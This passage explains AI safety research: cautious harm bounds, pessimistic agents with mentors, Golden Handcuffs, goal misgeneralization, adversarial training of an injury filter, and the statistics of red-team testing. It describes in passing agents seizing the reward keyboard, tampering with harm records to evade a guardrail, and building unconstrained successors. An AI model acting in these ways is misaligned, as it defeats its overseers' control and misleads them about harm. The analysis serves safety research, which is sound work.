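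We can't tell from the theorem when this stage begins, and before then the rule can badly underestimate the risk of harm. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 1% and gives an action a 90% chance of harm, while a rival hypothesis has a weight of 90% and gives it a 2% chance. Multiplying each weight by the chance of harm gives 0.009 for the true hypothesis and 0.018 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 2%.

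The delay depends on how well the data distinguish the theories. If a rival starts with 1,000 times the truth's weight and predicts each observation 0.0001 bits worse, it takes about 100,000 observations for their weights to become equal. Theories that differ mainly about rare disasters may be this hard to distinguish. The bound for dependent data has no such delay, but someone has to choose α without knowing the truth's prior weight.

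### Averaging in the Scientist AI proposal

In other work, several of the same researchers recommend averaging. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would answer a question by averaging the predictions of all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. One of its uses would be as a guardrail for other AI systems.

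Averaging over theories protects against the overconfidence of committing to one. Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data, so if two theories fit equally well, the network may learn either. Suppose the first gives an action an 80% chance of harm and the second gives it none. A network that learns the second predicts no risk, whereas an equally weighted average gives 40%, which would exceed any sensible limit. Averaging protects much less when the first theory has a weight of 1 in 1,000, because the average is then 0.08%.

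The contrast with the harm bound is only partial, because the proposed guardrail would also raise a warning if harm were plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals, even when the averaged probability was below the limit. Bengio had earlier stated the cautious rule simply in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024): reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm.

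If the weights are right and the losses are limited, acting on the average across hypotheses gives the best results over many decisions. The cautious rule gives up some of that benefit in case a low-weight hypothesis is true.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that uses the same caution to choose actions, whereas a guardrail only blocks them. The agent takes hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight reaches a share β of the total, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those hypotheses.

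Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples hypotheses about the world and the mentor's policy from its posteriors. The mentor acts if that policy's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no rate for either.

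Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Nobody has to define E for the agent. The proof uses an imaginary environment that matches the true one until E happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards:

1. Until E happens, the imaginary and true environments fit the data equally well. The ratio of their weights, c, therefore stays constant.
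2. The truth's weight is unlikely to fall far, by the same argument as in the harm bound, so the imaginary environment's weight is unlikely to fall far either.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the imaginary environment is always among the hypotheses the agent considers.
4. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers another policy, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor takes over.

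The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is again the truth's prior weight. If c and w are both 0.001, keeping this below 5% requires a β of at least 99.999995%. A more complicated event generally has a smaller c, so it requires even more pessimism. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the truth gains weight before the agent takes over. Raising w to ½ would lower the required β to 99.9975%, but the mentor's demonstrations don't change c unless E happens.

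The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. This causes no problems because both actions have precedents.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gets similar caution from an ordinary average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little gain from a novel plan but still considers a large loss possible.

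Let p be the posterior probability that every reward from now on will be −L. The agent's expected value, scaled as a weighted average of future rewards, is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p.

The mentor takes over when the value falls to −1 or below, as it must if p is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. With L at about 40,000, a probability of 1 in 20,000 would have the same effect as it has under the cutoff in the harm bound. If the loss is large enough, a hypothesis with very little weight can therefore trigger the takeover even under averaging.

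The prior is a universal one, like Solomonoff's, so it includes hypotheses on which everything continues as before until E first happens, after which all rewards are −L. No data can count against the imagined change before E happens. Suppose the shortest program that recognises E from the agent's history and next action is K bits long. The theorem states that the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to cause E if

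L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that depends on the universal computer. If K is 20 and C is zero, L has to be about a million. If C is 100, it has to be about 10³⁶.

The protection continues after a mentor first causes E by mistake. The optimiser can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L/2^(K + C). The larger L is, the more precedents are needed before the optimiser can cause E itself.

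An event is "simple" here if a short program can recognise it from the agent's own record. The release of a dangerous pathogen is easy to describe in English, but a program that recognises it from raw camera images might be very long. Some harmless moments are simple, so if L is large enough, the agent will hand control to a mentor at step 1,000,000 just because that number has a short description.

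A mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from the mentors' strategies. A random takeover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. *Golden Handcuffs* proves that, over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's expected value is noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate and allowed only one mentor.

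With a discount factor of 0.99, each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it. The random takeovers alone then have the mentor acting about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% of the time by step one trillion. With a single mentor, L = 999, and a prior weight of 0.001 on the truth, the theorem guarantees an average squared shortfall below 0.01 only after about 4 × 10²⁸ steps. The leading terms grow with the square of L, so extra protection quickly weakens this guarantee. The expected number of takeovers triggered by a low value has a fixed limit however long the agent runs, which is about 690,000 with these numbers.

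Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If success at a task would be a simple event that no mentor has ever brought about, the agent can't succeed at it either. The mentors also have to be safe. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor may then be unable to stop that successor.

### If no hypothesis is true

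The harm bound, the pessimistic agent's theorems and the performance results for Golden Handcuffs all assume that the truth has positive prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the harm bound, argues that this assumption is circular. Checking it would require verifying that one of the system's theories models the world correctly wherever harm is at stake, and the note argues that anyone who could verify this would hardly need the guarantee. It adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the assumption fails.

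The circularity is a serious problem, but the bound tolerates a small error. Suppose no theory is exactly true, but one always gives the data at least 1/c of their true probability. By the same proof, that theory's weight stays above δw/c with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is now its prior weight. Lowering the cutoff by a factor of c keeps it in the plausible set. If its harm estimates are at least as high as the true probabilities, the bound still holds.

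This tolerance does not last if the errors keep accumulating. In the earlier example, hypothesis A had the right failure rate but steadily lost weight to B, which predicted ordinary data slightly better and ruled failures out. After 1,000 steps without a failure, a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.00005 would still use A's correct rate of 1 in 10,000. But after about 1,400 such steps, A would drop out of the plausible set, and the bound on the failure rate would be zero.

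The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs is less vulnerable to a prior that excludes the true environment. Its proof adds an imagined disaster to the whole mixture of hypotheses rather than to the true environment, so it never uses the true environment's prior weight. If the real world lies outside the prior, the optimiser still can't be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to perform well and seldom need its mentors. Losing that guarantee is better than losing the safety guarantee, provided that the mentors are available and safe.

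### Recorded harm

A theory can be true of the data and still be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what counts as harm. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two fit the data equally well, so no amount of evidence changes the ratio of their weights.

Suppose these are the only two theories, and the real-harm theory starts with a tenth of the weight of the recorded-harm theory. If the agent considers an action that would cause harm and conceal it, the average probability of harm is about 9%. The cautious rule gives 100%, because the real-harm theory is still in the plausible set.

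Errors in the records change this. Suppose harm occurs but the records show none, and the real-harm theory gave that entry a probability of 1%, while the theory about records gave it 99%. One error cuts the real-harm theory's relative weight from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,000. A second cuts it to about 1 in 100,000, which is below the cutoff of 0.00005. The theorem does not prevent this, because the theory that correctly predicts the data is now the one about records. Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first error that an agent might cause. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the real-harm theory, and α is small enough, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

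Cohen and Hutter describe the same ambiguity for rewards. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number they type at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is true. A pessimistic agent judges seizing the keyboard by whichever hypothesis gives the lower value, which is small because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

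### Finding the alarming hypothesis

Nobody can run any of these designs in full. Golden Handcuffs requires an uncomputable prior, and the pessimistic agent is practical only with very simple sets of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posterior, but they expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

The obvious method is to sample theories and look for one that predicts harm. To have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior weight of 0.00005, a guardrail needs about 60,000 samples, assuming the network gives the theory its correct weight. If the network mistakenly gives it a weight of one in a billion, the guardrail needs about 3 billion samples.

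Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger. If the network wrongly includes a far-fetched theory, the guardrail blocks too much, but checking the theory against the data can expose the mistake. The network's own samples will hardly ever reveal that a plausible theory is missing. Bengio suggests drawing some samples from a more exploratory generator and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have also missed.

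*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee relative to the exact posterior, but leaves open whether even that posterior would be enough to identify the relevant hazards. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve would, like Suwandi's planner, tend to find any hazardous actions the guardrail misses.

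## Experiments that compare average-case and worst-case methods

In 2018, Paul Christiano argued that a powerful AI system needs more than good average performance on its training distribution. If its failures can quickly cause irreversible damage, it must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a situation, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought preventing every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of preventing the malign ones.

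One of Christiano's proposals was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophes and developers train the system on whatever it finds. The adversary will probably miss something. To illustrate this, Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. If deployment involves a million times as much experience as testing, it will reveal about 20 failures that testing missed.

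He also suggested verification, meaning a proof that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for complex models, and someone first has to specify what counts as bad behaviour. Finally, he suggested looking inside the model. Gradient descent makes a model competent only at what it practises in training, so a malign failure should rely on machinery that already runs on ordinary training data. Inspecting that machinery might reveal the danger in advance. But if developers keep training away the problems they can see, the model may be left with only the problems that inspection misses.

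### An injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejects any generated sentence that seems to introduce an injury. An injury that the classifier misses stands in for a catastrophe.

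The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

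With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Performance on ordinary text did not change. Each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of about 100,000. This test could not have detected even a large improvement, because halving the true miss rate would mean only about one fewer miss.

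Much of the reliability on ordinary text came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any sentence it scored as more than 0.18% likely to be injurious. That excluded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

The snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not fixed. The team later acknowledged falling well short of their aim, which was a filter with no failures they could find. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. They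 also realised that a classifier can fail this task just by misunderstanding a sentence, which in Christiano's terms is a benign failure.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warned that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case capability, because adversaries could defeat even systems that were superhuman in a narrow domain.

### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

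More recent experiments address malign failures directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that keep their skills in new situations but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, or levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse might learn to go to the corner (a proxy goal) instead of the cheese.

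A level distinguishes the two goals if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner do this. Let s be the share of such levels in training and d their share in deployment. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem states that if s is at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this standard:

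1. On levels that don't distinguish the goals, the proxy policy earns the maximum return.
2. On each of the others it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most s, and hence at most ε.
3. In deployment it loses more than some amount C on each distinguishing level, so its average loss there is more than dC.

Suppose s and ε are both 1%, every deployment level distinguishes the goals, and C is 0.9. The policy then loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.9 in deployment. The division rule also implies that a small average loss in training can accompany a large loss in deployment.

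The second theorem concerns training for low worst-case regret. Regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to keep that regret low. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels.

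The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole maze. A single policy can then act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore on average over any distribution of mazes.

This is why using the minimax rule loses nothing here, although it lost a great deal in the earlier decision about releasing a possibly unsafe system. The mouse can tell the mazes apart, so it can do well in one without doing worse in another. If it could not tell which maze it was in, the bound would have to include the lowest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve without that knowledge.

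### Results as the informative levels become rare

The theorems show what each objective permits, but not what training will produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents in three small environments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as reference points, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

The average-case method was domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. It was compared with two methods that store levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those. PLR⊥ can store only levels drawn from the random mix, while ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could change the walls or the mouse's starting point but not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

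Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return on a level. The practical method estimated this return as the highest the agent had achieved there. For comparison, the researchers calculated the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
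| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, domain randomization produced agents that did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on the others. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when the share was 1%. Agents trained using ACCEL with exact regret learned it in all three environments at every positive share tested, even 1 in 100,000.

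Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing misdirected agents after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, it did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The result also depended on how easily the agent could learn each goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. When the researchers used one channel for each, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomization at low shares. The first theorem can't predict this, because it proves that a misdirected policy is possible but doesn't estimate how often training finds one. Buck Shlegeris's point, that what matters is how common bad models are, therefore still applies.

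### Where regret-based training failed

In Keys and Chests, where opening a chest uses up a key, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, where collecting spare keys wastes time. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels with so few chests, so the highest return it had recorded on them was far below the true maximum. Its estimated regret was therefore small, and ACCEL concentrated on other levels.

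Most of the other regret-based methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary found too few of them. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if the researchers let it create them by altering levels, for example by moving the cheese anywhere in the maze. Some agents also had blind spots, failing at some of the 122 cheese positions the researchers tested in one maze.

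The definition of the worst case also mattered. The researchers tried an adversary that searched for levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. It tended to select mazes in which walls made the cheese unreachable. For most training mixes, about 80% of its stored levels were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. Agents trained this way did badly even with the cheese in the corner, because they rarely earned a reward to learn from. Searching for high regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of zero.

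Marklund and colleagues object that regret, the shortfall from the best possible outcome, does not distinguish a missed benefit from harm. Suppose that deploying no agent is worth 0 in each of two situations. In the first, the agent achieves 40 out of a possible 100, so the regret is 60. In the second, the best possible value is 10 and the agent's actions bring it down to −40, so the regret is 50. The adversary picks the first situation for training because its regret is higher, although the agent does harm only in the second.

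Two studies from 2026 address the difficulty of estimating regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and do worse in larger environments. Its new estimate outperformed the existing ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This criterion might overlook the important levels for a mouse that always ignores the cheese, because the mouse would fail them every time.

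Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that regret-based training will improve as AI does, because a more capable system is also a better adversary. But they assume that the reward is correct even on rare levels. A developer who never thought of a situation may well have specified the wrong reward for it, and the adversary would then train the agent towards the wrong goal.

### The exploding bandit

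Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails, including the one that uses the most alarming plausible hypothesis, on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. The agent can see each arm's features, but it starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from noisy rewards.

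The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which ends the episode and counts as a death. The researchers set this threshold at the best arm's typical average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each result is an average over 10,000 episodes.

Every guardrail blocks an arm if the arm's estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. The guardrails differ in where they get the estimate. The cautious guardrail's cutoff α determines how much weight a hypothesis needs to count as plausible.

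| Source of the estimate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability (for comparison) | almost none at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% | generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | none at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | generally lower than with the true probability |
| Most alarming plausible hypothesis, α near 0 | few, even at looser limits | low, because it blocks almost everything |
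| The same, middling α | similar to the posterior average | similar to the posterior average |
| The same, α near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it |

The simpler rule for independent data was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with α near 0. The simpler rule's assumptions do not hold in this experiment, because the agent's choice of arms changes as it learns.

Even with the true probabilities, a 10% limit on the risk of death at each step allows many deaths. An agent that takes that risk at every step has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

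The conditions were also ideal for the posterior average, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same prior that the agent used. Arms that the average put at 5% risk would therefore explode 5% of the time across episodes. The main reason to use a more cautious estimate is that the prior may be wrong, and the experiment did not test that case.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Their theorem guarantees this with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true list, 1 in 1,024. This bound is above zero only when α is below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed.

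When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. Its high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, which matter less for safety.

### A trap and a wrong prior

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests a wrong prior. It begins with a choice between two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can change these probabilities at every step, so past results don't predict future ones.

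The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, because that arm's lowest possible reward probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Its average regret is at most 0.3 per step, reached when arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. A classical agent whose prior makes it certain that arm 1 is better could have an average regret of 0.5 per step. But the paper acknowledges that a uniform prior over the two ranges would also favour arm 2. The comparison therefore shows the danger of one bad prior, which other Bayesian agents may not have.

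In a second experiment, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents assign risky worlds a prior probability of either 99% or 1%.

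| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent matched the infra-Bayesian one exactly when it had the right prior. With the wrong prior, it kept pulling the trapped arm and suffered a catastrophe in most runs. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with catastrophes in 64.5% of runs.

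The prior had to be very wrong to cause this. Pulling the trapped arm loses an average of 10 per pull to catastrophes and gains only 0.4 in ordinary reward. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives reward more often will therefore avoid the trapped arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. An agent that gave the two kinds of world equal weight would be as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent.

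When 99% of worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically earned only about 30 over 100 pulls, while the better arm earns about 70. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, whereas the Bayesian agent had one in 1.5% of runs. On these figures, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would give a higher average reward only if a catastrophe reduced the reward by more than roughly 2,600, instead of 1,000. Someone for whom even one catastrophe is unacceptable might still prefer the infra-Bayesian agent.

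The infra-Bayesian agent succeeded because its designers had given it the right list of dangers. If they had added the possibility that the lower-paying arm is trapped, that arm would have a worst-case value of −9.7 per pull, and the better-paying arm −9.3. An agent that knew which arm paid more often would then start with the better-paying arm, which is trapped in 99% of the worlds in the first three rows of the table. The maze experiments also depend on their designers, because the adversary could train the mouse only on levels that the researchers had made it possible to find. Toy environments can show whether a method works when researchers know the class of cases and can search it, but not whether the designer of a real system has included the right cases.

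## What a run of tests without failures shows

Designers of toy environments can list the dangers in advance, but developers of real systems usually have only a record of tests, which often contains no failures of the most serious kinds. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, the prior if there is one, and some assumptions that Bayesians and frequentists share.

### The zero-failure bound

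Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, it had a chance of (1 − p)^n of doing so. This chance falls as p rises, and it equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A system with a failure rate above this value would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so the value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The guarantee is worst-case over hypotheses because, whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound below it in at most 5% of test runs.

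The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 tests, the exact bound is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 3 million times in a billion uses.

Stronger claims require far more tests. The chance of any failure in a million uses is below 5% only if the failure rate is below about 1 in 20 million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 million tests without a failure, or 58 for every use.

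### Two priors and the next million uses

A Bayesian can use the same 1,000 failure-free tests to directly estimate the probability of at least one failure in the next million uses.

Start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over this prior, the chance of passing n tests is 1/(n + 1). The chance of passing m more after passing n is therefore

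(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, this is 0.1%, so the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%.

Now suppose the prior gives a 90% chance that the system never fails and spreads the other 10% uniformly over all failure rates. A clean run is certain if the system never fails, but has only a 1 in 1,001 chance under the uniform part. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the uniform part falls from 10% to about 0.011%. The chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is about 0.01%, roughly 9,000 times lower than under the first prior.

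This figure is low mainly because most of the uniform part's weight is on high failure rates, which 1,000 tests easily rule out. If the remaining 10% covers only rates below 1 in 100,000, the tests hardly affect it, and the figure rises to about 9%, even with the 90% unchanged.

| Prior | Chance of a failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 90% never fails, 10% uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.01% |
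| 90% never fails, 10% uniform from 0 to 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

A run of 1,000 tests without failures does little to distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in 100,000 uses. The imperfect system has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but it is almost certain to fail at least once in the next million uses. A perfect system always passes, so the result is nearly as likely for one system as for the other and barely changes the prior odds between them.

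More tests don't bring the estimates from the first two priors closer together. After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is 50% under the uniform prior and about 1 in 18 million under the second. Both figures have fallen, but the ratio between them has grown from 9,000 to 9 million.

The frequentist bound doesn't depend on a prior, so after 1,000 tests without failures it is 0.3% for everyone. But if the failure rate could be anywhere between 0 and 0.3%, the chance of a failure in the next million uses could be anywhere from 0 to practically 100%. Narrowing that range requires further information or assumptions, such as extrapolating from less serious failures or taking the least favourable prior from a chosen set.

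### How far a clean result shifts the odds

People with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of "risky" by this ratio gives the posterior odds. If the harm rate is p in the risky case and half of p in the acceptable case, n clean tests have a ratio of

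[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Suppose p is 0.1% and the test is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The ratio is 0.77, so after a run without failures, someone who thought the two cases equally likely would lower the probability of "risky" only from 50% to 43%. If p is 1%, the same result lowers it to 7%.

| Clean tests needed | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
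| To halve the odds of "risky" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| For a risky system to pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

Kaur defines a testing budget's "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can shift the odds within that budget. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold is about half as high if the alternative to "risky" is a system that never fails. For harms rarer than the threshold, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

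Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides more evidence than a single observed failure. This is less surprising given that a system with that harm rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer hypothesis.

Someone deciding whether to release the system needs the prior again. Suppose releasing a risky system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even. Then the clean result must cut the odds that the system is risky a hundredfold to justify release, which takes 915 tests at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 that the system is risky, the 1% case takes about 1,350 tests.

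A test that better distinguishes risky systems from acceptable ones can provide stronger evidence than a larger test. Let q₁ be the chance that a test finds harm in a risky system, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If the test finds no harm, the odds that the system is risky are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). For example, if an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reduce the odds as much.

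If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If it succeeds equally often against acceptable and unacceptable systems, its failure is no evidence that a system is acceptable. Developers who report only an attack success rate leave out how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable systems, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

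These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to obtain. To estimate q₁, testers need a model known to have the fault, and Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Testers must also count 100 prompts from an expert as a single trial if the expert adapted each one to the last reply.

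### Error bars for small evaluations

The usual error bar for an evaluation is based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. With N questions and an observed failure share f, the 95% interval is f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/N). If there are no failures, f is 0 and the interval has zero width, so the formula implies certainty after any number of tests, even three.

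In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at N = 100, and less often on smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval, a frequentist method designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

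Both did well in the simulations, but the simulated success rates came from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian interval assumes. Harris and Breheny's proof shows that this guarantees correct coverage on average. Coverage can still be wrong when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and 100 tests produce no failures, the interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6% and misses the true rate. Any observed failures would move the interval higher, so its coverage at that rate is zero. The error is at least a cautious one, since the interval overstates the failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the prior was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual formula.

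A run without failures also shows less when the prompts resemble each other. If a benchmark contains families of 25 similar prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, Kaur estimates that its prompts carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent ones. For 520 prompts, that raises the zero-failure bound from about 0.6% to roughly 2%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

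Such a model is hierarchical, meaning that each task has its own failure rate and these rates come from a common distribution, which the evaluator estimates from all the tasks together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, designed for evaluations that have a nested structure and in which testing the most advanced systems is expensive.

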